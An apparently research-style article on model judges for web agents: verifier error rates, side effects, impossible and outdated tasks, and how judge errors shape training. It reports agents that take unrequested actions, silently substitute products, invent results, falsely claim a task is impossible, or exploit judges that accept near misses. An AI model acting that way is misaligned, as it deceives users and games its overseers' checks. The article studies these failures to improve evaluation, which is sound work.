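The Universal Verifier had the same difficulty at first. Early versions marked attempts as failures over minor issues, such as an agent's unsupported inference that most courses on Coursera can be audited for free. The first author added a general rule to separate "nitpicks" from critical failures, and Rosset and colleagues credit such insights with large gains in agreement with human labels. The automated research agent later added a more concrete test, which asked whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, and listed approximate walking times as an example of a harmless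 inaccuracy. The change corrected more than ten false negatives.

Making the judge more forgiving can let real failures through. Rosset and colleagues undid any change by the research agent that raised the false positive rate. They reversed three changes because the process false positive rate had reached 5.9 or 8.8 percent (two or three of about 34 failed attempts). With so few failures, a single verdict could decide whether a change was kept. Agreement (kappa) also ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across identical runs, so small improvements from a new rule are hard to distinguish from chance.

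Better measurement cannot settle every disagreement. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an answer about where NeurIPS 2025 takes place may leave out its secondary venue in Mexico City. The omission may matter to someone booking a trip but not to someone checking the main location. The judge is given only the question, so the trainer has to choose a standard and apply it consistently to the agent's training data and the labels used to test the judge.

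### Actions the user did not request

An agent can meet every requirement and still do something the user did not want. In one attempt, the user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also added the sensor to the cart. A rubric written from the task would probably not mention this, because there are too many possible unwanted actions to list in advance.

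The Universal Verifier checks separately for side effects after scoring the rubric. A material side effect, such as an extra item in the cart, almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only partially, according to its severity. The verifier found between 0.002 and 0.020 such side effects per attempt, depending on the agent and benchmark.

AgentRewardBench's experts found more, but Lù and colleagues asked them a broader question, whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that *could* lead to unintended side effects. The published results imply that the experts answered yes for 72 of the 1,106 attempts in the test set, or 6.5 percent.

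Model judges were poor at identifying these attempts. GPT-4o mini, reading the final page as text, flagged 71 percent of them, but its precision was only 7.2 percent, compared with about 6.5 percent for flagging attempts at random. GPT-4o flagged 92 percent with a precision of 7.7 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged only 35 percent with a precision of 14.0 percent. The judges may have counted any unnecessary click as a possible side effect, although Lù and colleagues did not test this.

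Such a judge would be a wasteful filter for training data. GPT-4o mini's figures imply that it flagged about 700 of the 1,106 attempts. Discarding the flagged attempts would remove nearly two-thirds of the data and still leave 21 of the 72 attempts that the experts had marked.

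## Tasks that cannot be completed

Even a perfect agent cannot complete some tasks. A shop may have sold out of shoes in the user's size, or a site may ask for a password that the agent doesn't have. An obstacle like this, outside the agent's control, is called a blocker. If a blocker makes a task impossible, every attempt that a judge accepts as completed is a false positive. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses the same logic to study agents that set up software projects. Since an impossible task has no valid solution, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

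On websites, an agent may be wrong that a task is impossible. An honest report of what blocked the task can also help the user, even though it isn't what they asked for, so a trainer has to decide how much to reward such a report.

### What blocks an agent

Rosset and colleagues list four groups of factors that an agent can't control. The groups differ in whether anyone else could complete the task.

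| Blocker | Examples | Who could still complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A login wall, a CAPTCHA, a site that refuses visitors from the agent's region | The user, or the agent in a different browser session |
| Nothing to find | A discontinued product, a closed business | Nobody |
| Not available now | A sold-out hotel, an item out of stock | Anyone, if stock or a room becomes available |
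| No match | No search result meets all the user's conditions | Anyone, if the user relaxes a condition |

Access problems often come from the test setup. AssistantBench, one of the benchmarks in AgentRewardBench, starts its tasks at a search engine whose homepage blocks automated browsers. Lù and colleagues switched to DuckDuckGo because otherwise no agent could have completed the tasks. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran their evaluations on browsers hosted by Browserbase, which websites block less often. When a website still blocked the agent, they retried the task without Browserbase. A judge given only the first attempt can't determine whether the second would have worked.

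### Impossible tasks and abandoned ones

An agent that gives up on a feasible task may end with the same message as one that was actually blocked. Rosset and colleagues therefore count giving up after a single failed attempt as a controllable mistake.

AgentRewardBench includes 21 tasks from a WorkArena++ category of infeasible tasks, in which the agent should report the problem. In the Pittsburgh driving task, however, the agent reported the task as unfeasible even though the answer was on the screen, and the judge marked the attempt as a success. The judge wrote that "all actions were confined to the task of finding the travel time". Lù and colleagues attribute the error to the judge misunderstanding an action that the agent had misused. The judge's sentence also reads like an answer to whether the agent had caused side effects, a question it had to answer in the same reply.

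The driving task is an easy case, because one screenshot disproves the agent's report. An empty list of search results is harder to interpret, since it may mean that no flight exists or that the agent entered the wrong month. A judge has to check the search settings as well as the empty page before accepting the report.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and never stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", long before YouTube existed. The agent sorted the videos by upload date and kept scrolling. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on requests for products, form fields or code repositories that don't exist. The agents could always report the problem or message the user, but they frequently ignored signs that the task was infeasible.

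### How often agents continue

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured this on a larger scale, with agents that call software tools instead of operating a browser. They had three strong models solve existing tasks, then removed from each task the tools that every successful attempt had used. A task that required a payment, for example, might lose its only payment tool. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks.

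Before starting each task, the agents had to decide whether it was feasible. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which an agent continued.

| Model | Success rate on the original tasks | False continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

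Models that did better on the original tasks were not reliably better at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate of the nine models tested, yet continued on more than half of the infeasible tasks. Models continued especially often on τ-bench, a set of retail and airline tasks that involve long exchanges with a customer, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1 percent of the infeasible tasks. Reasoning lowered the rate, and splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average from 54.6 to 17.5 percent.

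Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that about 94 percent were infeasible. The other 6 percent could account for up to a quarter of the tasks on which GPT-5.5 continued, so its true error rate may be somewhat lower.

An agent that continues may still discover the problem later and report it, so these figures are not rates of false completion. Cheng and colleagues' four metrics also leave out false refusals, in which an agent declines a task it could have done. An agent that refused everything would have a perfect false continue rate. A trainer who rewards reports of impossibility needs to measure both errors, since reducing one can easily increase the other.

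Judges may share the agents' tendency to assume that a task is feasible. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld-Pro, human annotators marked the current subgoal as infeasible about three times as often as the GPT-5.6 Sol judge did. A web judge with the same tendency would reject some honest reports that a task cannot be completed.

### Substitutes, inventions and honest reports

Suppose a user asks for black running shoes in a certain size, and the shop has only navy ones left. The agent buys the navy pair and doesn't mention the change, which Rosset and colleagues call unauthorised substitution. The record shows the right model, the right size and a finished checkout, all of which a judge might look for in a successful purchase. This makes it more persuasive than an honest report that the black pair was unavailable, which would leave the order unfinished.

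Using a different website can be acceptable even when substituting a different product isn't. If one site blocks the agent and it gets the correct result from another, the Universal Verifier counts the attempt as a success. But the same team's list of agent errors includes silently switching sources. The two rules are consistent if the agent tried the requested site first and told the user about the change. A judge that reads only the final answer can't check whether the agent tried the requested site first.

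The agent may also invent a result, such as a price for a room that the hotel no longer offers. Cheng and colleagues found that several models gave correct answers even without the tools they needed, and took this as a sign that the models had memorised the test data. A web agent could also recall last year's price for a page it can't open. The judge has to reject that answer because the agent has no evidence for it, even if it looks plausible or happens to be right.

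Whether an honest report that a task can't be completed counts as success can depend on one sentence in the instruction. In an example from Awadallah and colleagues, the user wanted a room at the Legoland Hotel in California through Orbitz, and asked the agent to say so if none was available. The agent searched for the right hotel and dates, found a sold-out notice and reported it. A model judge gave the agent a process score of 1.00 and marked the outcome as a success. If the user hadn't asked to be told when no room was available, the same actions and answer would have been an outcome failure under the Universal Verifier's rules.

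### Full marks for process, failure on outcome

The Universal Verifier's process score doesn't penalise an agent for a blocker, but its outcome verdict still depends on what the user received.

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A blocker stopped the agent, which reported it clearly and tried no alternative | Success | Failure |
| The agent got past the blocker through another source and delivered a correct result | Success | Success |
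| The agent chose the wrong product or missed an available option | Loses points | Failure, if the mistake affects the goal |
| The agent made a claim that the screenshots contradict | Loses points | Failure |

If an agent finds the right product but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart, it receives full process credit. The outcome is still a failure because the cart is empty. A single score would group this agent either with agents that finished the task or with agents that chose the wrong product.

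The rules are less clear about how hard the agent must try. Rosset and colleagues give full credit to an agent that reports a blocker without trying an alternative, but they also penalise giving up after one failed attempt. The first rule makes sense for a login wall, where repeated clicking is pointless, and the second for a failed search, where different keywords might help. Neither exactly covers an agent that tries a second site, fails there too and reports both failures, so the criteria written for each task have to settle how much credit it gets.

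The process verdict is also less reliable than the outcome verdict. On the external set of CUAVerifierBench, the verifier accepted 20 percent of attempts that people had marked as process failures and 8 percent of those they had marked as outcome failures. This difference matters when a trainer selects data by the process score alone.

### What Fara-1.5's filters let through

Awadallah and colleagues selected their data this way for Fara-1.5, Microsoft's successor to Fara-7B. A stronger agent built on GPT-5.4, which they call the solver, attempted the tasks, and the smaller Fara-1.5 models learned to imitate its accepted attempts. An attempt on a live website had to pass three filters:

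1. **Correctness.** The Universal Verifier's process score must be at least 0.8.
2. **Efficiency.** A second judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions, and must rate the attempt at least 4 out of 5.
3. **Critical points.** A third judge checks that the agent consulted the user when it lacked permission or information, and rejects attempts that took an irreversible step without approval.

None of the three requires the user's goal to have been met, so a well-executed attempt that ends at a blocker can enter the training data. On the team's synthetic sites, correctness depends on the site's database or a reference answer instead.

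On WebTailBench v1.5, the solver succeeded on process in 79.6 percent of attempts and on outcome in 57.4 percent. At least 22.2 percent of attempts therefore passed on process but failed on outcome, which is at least 28 percent of those that passed on process. The training data may contain a smaller share of such attempts, since the tasks were different and the other two filters removed some attempts.

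Blockers probably explain only part of that gap. Awadallah and colleagues also analysed GPT-5.4's errors on two other benchmarks. A CAPTCHA, login wall or broken page had blocked the agent in 2.4 percent of the WebVoyager attempts in which a model judge found an error, and in 4.1 percent of those on Online-Mind2Web. Incomplete execution was far more common, at 72.2 and 80.3 percent. However, the evaluation setup reduced blocking, and the blocker category doesn't explicitly include sold-out items.

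Near misses can pass the first filter too. Fara-1.5-9B, the middle-sized model, had to find chemistry jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, on LinkedIn. One of the five listings it returned was in nearby Verona. The outcome judge marked the attempt as a failure, yet its process score was 0.94. This attempt came from an evaluation, but a solver attempt with the same score would have met the correctness threshold.

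Of the other two filters, the efficiency judge should reject an agent that scrolls endlessly through YouTube. It might also reject an agent that tried several sensible searches before reporting that an item was unavailable, and prefer one that gave up after the first search. The critical-point judge should reject an agent that invents a phone number to get past a form. Neither judge is designed to check whether a blocker the agent reports is real, so that depends on the process score.

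Awadallah and colleagues also discard some attempts before the filters apply. The solver can ask a simulated user questions, but if it asks for help with a real login or purchase, the system stops and discards the attempt. Reporting a login wall without asking for help doesn't trigger this rule. The training data may therefore favour reporting a login wall over asking the user to log in, even though both responses are honest.

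Some blocked attempts may be intentional. The model that proposes tasks for live websites is told whether to make each one solvable or impossible. Another model then keeps only tasks that describe something real and have a clear goal, which may remove requests for things that don't exist. The training mix also includes examples that pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, and the agent should decline these. They belong to a category that makes up only 0.1 percent of the mix, and they teach the agent to notice a missing button, not to report honestly at the end of a long search.

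### Four reward rules

Trainers can handle a blocked task in four main ways. The table shows the intended reward for four kinds of attempt when an item really is unavailable and the judge makes no mistakes. A completed feasible task earns 1, and $h$ is the reward chosen for an honest report.

| Rule | Unreported substitute | Invented result | Honest report after a proper search | Report after one careless search |
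|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the task | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Reward an honest report | 0 | 0 | $h$ | 0 |
| Reward effort | Partial | Partial | 1 | Partial |

The consequences below follow from the rules themselves, not from training runs that compared them.

The simplest rule is to give every attempt at an impossible task a score of zero, which would be mostly harmless with a perfect judge. But a real judge sometimes accepts a substitute or an invented result, while an honest report that the task can't be done still earns nothing. The rule therefore favours whichever false completion the judge is most likely to accept. The original WebTailBench created a similar incentive by penalising agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even when they could continue only by making up personal information. Awadallah and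 colleagues changed this in version 1.5, which counts stopping there as a success.

Dropping blocked tasks avoids this incentive, but the agent then gets no practice in reporting a blocker. The trainer also has to know which tasks are blocked. If the system drops a task whenever the agent reports a problem, an agent that gives up on difficult tasks is not penalized, and attempts where the agent substituted another item undetected remain in the data. Separately checking that the item is unavailable would be safer, but the check has to happen close to the time of the attempt.

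Rewarding honest reports teaches the behaviour most users would want, but it also makes giving up attractive. Suppose the agent completes a feasible task with probability $s$ if it tries, and the judge accepts a false report of impossibility with probability $f$. Trying earns $s$ on average, and giving up at once earns $fh$. The reward for a report must therefore be less than $s/f$. On a truly impossible task, let $a$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest report and $g$ the probability that it accepts a substitute as a full success. Honesty pays better only if $ah$ is greater than $g$. Together, the two conditions are

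$$\frac{g}{a} < h < \frac{s}{f}.$$

If the agent succeeds on 20 percent of feasible tasks and the judge accepts 30 percent of false reports, the reward $h$ must be below 0.67. If the judge also accepts 90 percent of honest reports and 10 percent of substitutes, $h$ must be above 0.11. A value of 0.4 would meet both limits. But if the agent succeeds on only 3 percent of feasible tasks, the upper limit falls to 0.10 and no value meets both. Such a weak agent would earn more reward by giving up on feasible tasks, by substituting items on impossible ones, or both. The trainer would first need a judge that accepts fewer false reports or fewer substitutes.

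Comparing several attempts at the same task can expose false reports that it cannot be completed. If the task is to buy a pair of black shoes and one agent buys them, another agent that reported them as unavailable was probably wrong. This only works if the judge verifies the purchase carefully. If the judge counts the purchase of a navy pair as a success, a correct report that the black shoes were unavailable will look false.

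Rewarding effort favours careful searching and clear reports, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether the user is satisfied. But an agent can earn most of the points without producing a useful result, as in the AirAsia example.

Fara-1.5's filter for live websites is a rule of this kind. The 9-billion-parameter model did better than Fara-7B on all three browser benchmarks, but the solver, environments and verifiers had also changed, so the improvement is weak evidence for the rule. A trainer could keep the process score for blocked attempts and require outcome success for all others. This would exclude the Verona attempt and keep an honest report of a sold-out hotel, if the judge can tell a real blocker from an agent's false claim of one.

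## Websites that change during training

A website may change after a developer writes a task, making the task impossible by the time an agent attempts it. The task may also remain possible but have a different answer or need different steps. Any of these changes can make a judge's verdict wrong, even if the same judge would have been right before the website changed.

### Expired tasks, new answers and redesigned pages

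A task expires when it no longer has a valid solution. *Fara-7B* (2025) gives examples of how this can happen in WebTailBench: a travel date passes, a restaurant closes, a shop discontinues a product, or a business stops hiring. Any completion of an expired task that the judge accepts is a false positive.

Sometimes a task remains possible but its correct answer changes. One WebGym task is "Find out the date of the next Baden Marathon event", and its answer changes after every race. A judge that compares answers with last year's date will reject an agent that looked up the new date and accept one that repeated the old date.

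A page redesign that leaves the task and answer unchanged mainly affects programmatic checks, such as those that expect a particular web address. A model judge can usually follow a new layout, but it may reject a valid attempt if its criteria mention a button that the site has removed.

### How quickly tasks go out of date

Xue and colleagues published their audit of Mind2Web when the dataset was two years old. They found 47 percent of tasks invalid or outdated, counting both tasks that nobody could complete any more and tasks for which only the recorded route was out of date. *WebForge* (2026) cites *WebCanvas* (2024) as finding that 12 percent of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within one year. At a constant rate, about 23 percent would expire within two years, so the audit and *WebCanvas* probably counted different things.

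Xue and colleagues kept 167 of the original tasks for Online-Mind2Web, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. They promise to replace any task that expires with one of similar difficulty, which they measure by the number of steps a person needs. This helps keep agents' scores comparable between versions. The judge's error rate may still change, because one task can be harder to judge than another that takes the same number of steps.

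WebVoyager is not maintained in this way. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence WebVoyager* that more than 75 of its 643 tasks contain fixed dates. Developers have updated or removed tasks, but they disagree about which ones are impossible. Browser Use removed 55, Skyvern 8 and Convergence 3. According to Akkil and colleagues, many of the 55 were difficult but not impossible. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for web agents, also excludes 55 tasks, which it describes as outdated and not fixable by changing the dates.

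Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, removed 107 WebVoyager tasks: 48 that earlier work had treated as impossible, 43 on a site that blocked their agent, and 16 with outdated wording. When they ran one agent on the full benchmark, the judge accepted 17 of its attempts at those 107 tasks. All 17 would be false positives if all the tasks were impossible, but some may only have been difficult, so the number of errors is unknown without human labels.

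Stored reference answers can also become outdated. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) tested an agent on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark published the same year. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition of the quantity the task asked for.

The same problem affects training data. Kar and colleagues collected attempts on live websites, some of which failed because of timeouts or changed task criteria. They relied on a model judge to remove the failures and kept about 51,700 attempts for fine-tuning.

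### A price that changes before the check

Suppose a user asks an agent for the current price of a pair of headphones. The shop charges \$79 until noon and \$89 afterwards. The trainer stored \$79 as the reference answer a week ago. The table shows the verdicts of three judges that make no other mistakes. One reads the agent's screenshots, one opens the shop's page at 12:10, and one uses the stored answer.

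| Attempt | Correct verdict | Agent's screenshots | Page at 12:10 | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the page at 11:50 and reports \$79 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Opens the page at 11:50, misreads it and reports \$89 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Opens the page at 12:05 and reports \$89 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Never opens the page and reports \$79 from memory at 12:05 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

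The agents that correctly reported \$79 at 11:50 and \$89 at 12:05 may have made the same clicks. If their answers are compared with the stored answer of \$79, only the earlier attempt earns a reward. A judge that opens the page can treat even two identical 11:50 attempts differently if it checks one at 11:55 and the other at 12:10, after the price has changed. In both cases, the reward depends on something the agent could neither see nor control. The next section covers how such random errors affect training.

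Some judges, such as the one in *VeriCUA* (2026), examine the state of the machine after the agent has finished. This works well if nothing else alters the machine in the meantime, but on a live shopping site, other customers and the retailer can change what the judge finds. The agent's own success can also mislead the judge. If the agent buys the last pair of headphones, a judge that then opens the product page will see that they are sold out and may conclude that the purchase was impossible.

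A stored reference answer favours agents that rely on memory, because they may have learned the same outdated fact. This is a realistic risk, since an early version of Han's agent answered from memory after a CAPTCHA blocked it. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15 percent of WebVoyager tasks ask for facts that a model could probably recall or find with a simple search, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. If a sprinter broke that record, an agent that repeated the old time would still match an outdated reference answer.

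The judge model's own knowledge can be outdated in the same way. If a user asks for a manufacturer's newest phone, and that phone came out after the judge model's training data ended, the judge may reject the correct answer as an invention and accept last year's phone. A judge may also need to know the date of the attempt. WebGym's scoring criteria for the marathon task require only the date of the next event, so a judge that doesn't know when the attempt took place can't tell an upcoming race from a past one. No published study appears to have measured how often outdated knowledge causes a wrong verdict.

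### Repeated runs on live websites

*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised web agents, includes one of the few measurements of how much results vary on live sites. It tested two models with four memory methods and ran each combination three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.4 percentage points for every combination. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output, so the paper attributes the remaining variation mainly to the live web.

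That conclusion is doubtful, because other sources of variation can be just as large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' results still varied at temperature 0, on a benchmark with no live websites. Judges' verdicts also vary. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times, the success rates it gave to six agents had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. To separate these causes, researchers would need to judge the same saved attempts repeatedly and also repeat the attempts on the site.

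A stable success rate can also hide unstable individual rewards. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that two runs of the same web agent can have nearly the same success rate but different results on many tasks. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks succeed or fail like independent coin tosses and the rest always have the same result. The success rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points, yet about 100 tasks would have different results in two runs. Training uses the reward for each attempt, so the small variation in PersonaTrail's success rates is only weak evidence that rewards on live sites are consistent.

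Three runs close together are also weak evidence about change over several months. *TimeWarp* (2026) explains that longer studies are rare because researchers would have to repeat the experiment over a long period, during which the correct answers might also change.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) offers related evidence from agents that call online tools instead of using a browser. The paper repeated 246 recorded attempts on the live tool servers, which produced 938 completed calls. When a result differed from the recording, the tool had almost always worked but returned new data. The paper confirmed a broken tool in only 0.4 percent of calls, although the figure could be as high as 26 percent if every unexplained failure was permanent. If websites behave similarly, a training system that checks only for errors and crashes will miss most changes.

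### Why a judge's error rate changes

A judge's false positive rate can change from month to month even if its standards stay the same, because the rate depends on the attempts it evaluates. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o matched human outcome labels on 67 percent of Rosset and colleagues' internal attempts and 48 percent of their external ones. Those sets differ in tasks as well as dates, but a changing website also gives the judge a different mix of attempts.

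These invented figures show the effect of expiry alone. In the first month, an agent makes 1,000 attempts at valid tasks and succeeds in 300. The judge accepts 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. Later, a fifth of the tasks have expired without the trainer noticing. The agent performs as well as before on the other tasks, and the judge accepts 30 percent of attempts at the expired ones.

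| | First month | After expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 300 | 240 |
| Successes accepted | 270 | 216 |
| Failures | 700 | 760 |
| Failures accepted | 70 | 116 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 15% |
| Precision | 79% | 65% |

Even if the judge accepted only 10 percent of attempts at expired tasks, precision would fall to 74 percent because fewer attempts would succeed. The first month's human labels would not show either decline.

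Training can also change how websites respond. *WebGym* (Bai et al.) reports that websites blocked the agent more often as training went on, because some sites block frequent requests from the same server. The team used GPT-4o to detect blocked pages and kept a list of the sites responsible. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a system that retries failed page loads, records whether the agent or the website caused an attempt to end, and can stop using sites that repeatedly fail. These measures catch visible failures but not changes such as a new price, which leave the page looking normal.

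No published training run appears to have measured how website changes affect what an agent learns. A direct test would train one agent on a task collection without updates and another on a refreshed version, with the same judge and the same number of attempts. Comparing agents' scores before and after a site changes would not be enough, because the tasks may also have become harder.

### Keeping tasks and evidence current

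The simplest protection against a changing price is to judge the agent by its own time-stamped screenshots. Han suggests storing a time-stamped screenshot with every reference answer too. If the agent's answer differs from the reference, the trainer can compare the two screenshots to see whether the agent made a mistake or the site changed. The screenshots must still show the fact that decides the answer, and the judge must read it correctly.

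"Next Tuesday" in a task's instructions refers to a different date each week, so the trainer should replace it with an absolute date when the attempt starts and give the judge the same date. Akkil and colleagues use templates in which a hotel stay, for example, always begins 20 days after the run. The fixed interval also keeps difficulty steady, because an agent may have to click through more months of a calendar to reach a later date. In a task about locksmiths that are "open now", they replace "now" with 10 a.m.

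Changing only the year in a task's dates can create contradictions. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", but those dates ran from Sunday to Tuesday. Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved the dates of 64 travel tasks forward by three years and kept the day and month. In this task, that change would make the "weekend" run from Wednesday to Friday, and the judge would have to choose between the dates and the word "weekend" when grading the agent.

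For changes that no date can predict, *PersonaTrail* describes a check with several stages:

1. A program replays recorded attempts on the live website. If at least three reach their original final pages, the task stays in the benchmark.
2. If fewer than three do, a capable model receives the task with the correct target included and tries to complete it. If it succeeds, the task also stays.
3. If the model fails, the developers try to repair the task, for example by choosing a new product that fits the same preference. They exclude tasks they cannot repair and publish each updated version with a date.

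The replay takes little compute because it needs no language model, and the second stage can keep a valid task whose page layout has changed. But a replay can reach the right page without detecting that a price there has changed, so stored answers need a separate check. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose stored answers came from websites. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) also relies on periodic review.

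A trainer could add an expiry date to each task, so that the system stops using a flight-search task before its departure date. This would work for travel and events, but not for a task about a restaurant that closes unexpectedly.

People need to label a fresh sample of attempts at regular intervals to find out whether the judge's error rate has changed, because checking the tasks does not reveal this. They need to use the evidence saved during each attempt instead of today's page. Small samples will miss moderate changes. With 100 failed attempts from each month, a rise in the false positive rate from 10 to 15 percent would be about one standard error of the difference. The trainer would need about 350 from each month for the rise to be two standard errors.

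## How a wrong verdict changes the policy

Two judges with the same error rates can lead to very different agents. If a judge accepts failed attempts at random, training slows down but still favours success. If it keeps accepting one kind of failure, such as stopping at the cart without placing the order, training can teach the agent to fail in that way.

### Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour

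In the simplest model, the judge accepts every failed attempt with the same probability $\alpha$, its false positive rate, and rejects every successful one with probability $\beta$, its false negative rate. The headphone price that changed between the attempt and the check caused roughly this kind of error, because the agent could not see or control the change. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats such a judge as a noisy channel between the true outcome and the reward.

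Let $R^*$ be 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, and let $R$ be the judge's verdict. A success earns $1-\beta$ on average and a failure earns $\alpha$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid R^*]=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,R^* .$$

The average difference in reward between success and failure is therefore $1-\alpha-\beta$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts failures as often as successes. The error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their external set give a difference of 0.61 for the Universal Verifier and 0.28 for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o.

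The same factor appears in the training update. Let $g$ be the change to the agent's weights that makes a particular attempt more likely. REINFORCE multiplies $g$ by the reward and averages over attempts, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,g]=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[R^*g]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g].$$

The last term is zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so rewarding every attempt equally has no effect on average. The average update is therefore the one a perfect judge would have produced, multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. With a factor of 0.28, the trainer would need about 3.6 times as many updates of the same kind to move the agent equally far, and the random errors would also make each update less reliable.

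If the factor is negative, training favours failure. Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They ran each program against tests, then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems. The table shows the results after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

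| False positive rate | False negative rate | $1-\alpha-\beta$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast a model learns but not how good it eventually becomes, as long as the factor is positive. The experiment supports the claim about speed. The claim about eventual performance rests on their mathematics, because training stopped while the models with noisy rewards were still behind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, concludes that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. A web agent's trainer will usually have a fixed budget, because live web attempts are slow to collect.

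### What group normalisation changes

Many trainers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts each task several times. The update weights each attempt by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the average removes the constant $\alpha$ and leaves the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$, but dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. In a large group, the difference in advantage between success and failure is

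$$\frac{1-\alpha-\beta}{\sqrt{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}},$$

where $\bar q$ is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. The table applies this formula to the two judges above.

| Judge | $1-\alpha-\beta$ | Difference in advantage, agent succeeds 20% of the time | Difference in advantage, agent succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.59 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.95 |
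| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

A perfect judge accepts few of a weak agent's attempts. The standard deviation of its verdicts is then small, and dividing by it makes each rare success count for more. WebVoyager's judge accepts more than half of the attempts even from a weak agent, so the rare successes don't get this boost. For an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time, the signal is an eighth of what a perfect judge would provide.

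The standard deviation may also explain why the model in the Python experiment learned less from a judge with only false positives than from one with only false negatives, although both had a factor of 0.3. Early in training, most programs are wrong, so a judge that makes only false negatives accepts very few programs. Its standard deviation is therefore smaller, and the difference in advantage is larger. Rad and colleagues say the result supports their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, that progress is faster when there are no false negatives.

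Normalisation can also make a single false positive very influential. Suppose an agent fails a task eight times and the judge accepts one of the failures. The accepted attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If the judge had accepted four of the eight, each accepted attempt would have an advantage of 1 and each rejected one −1. An accepted attempt therefore gets the largest advantage on tasks where the judge rarely accepts anything, including impossible tasks. If the judge accepts or rejects all eight attempts, every advantage is zero.

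### Errors that depend on the behaviour

A judge of web agents accepts some failures more often than others. For example, it is more likely to accept a run in which the agent fills the cart but never places the order than one in which the agent says it couldn't find the product. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors systematic if they depend on the task and the output, and random if they depend only on whether the output is correct. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not to trigger random ones.

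The effect is easiest to calculate for rejection fine-tuning. Suppose the agent responds to a task with behaviour $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share $q_i$ of those. Out of $N$ attempts, the training set then contains $N p_i q_i$ examples of behaviour $i$. If the agent learns to reproduce the training set exactly, its new share of behaviour $i$ is

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,q_i}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}.$$

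The denominator is the judge's overall acceptance rate, so a behaviour becomes more common if the judge accepts it more often than the agent's average attempt, and less common otherwise.

In the following invented example, an honest failure is an attempt in which the agent says that it did not complete the task.

| Behaviour | Share at the start | Acceptance rate | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
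|---|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 20% | 0.90 | 55% | 73% |
| Near miss | 30% | 0.45 | 42% | 27% |
| Honest failure | 50% | 0.02 | 3% | 0.1% |

Out of 1,000 attempts in the first round, the judge accepts 180 true completions, 135 near misses and 10 honest failures, for an average acceptance rate of 32.5 percent. True completions and near misses are both accepted at above-average rates, so both become more common. By the second round, the agent completes the task more often and the average acceptance rate has risen to 69 percent. The rate for near misses is now below average, so their share falls.

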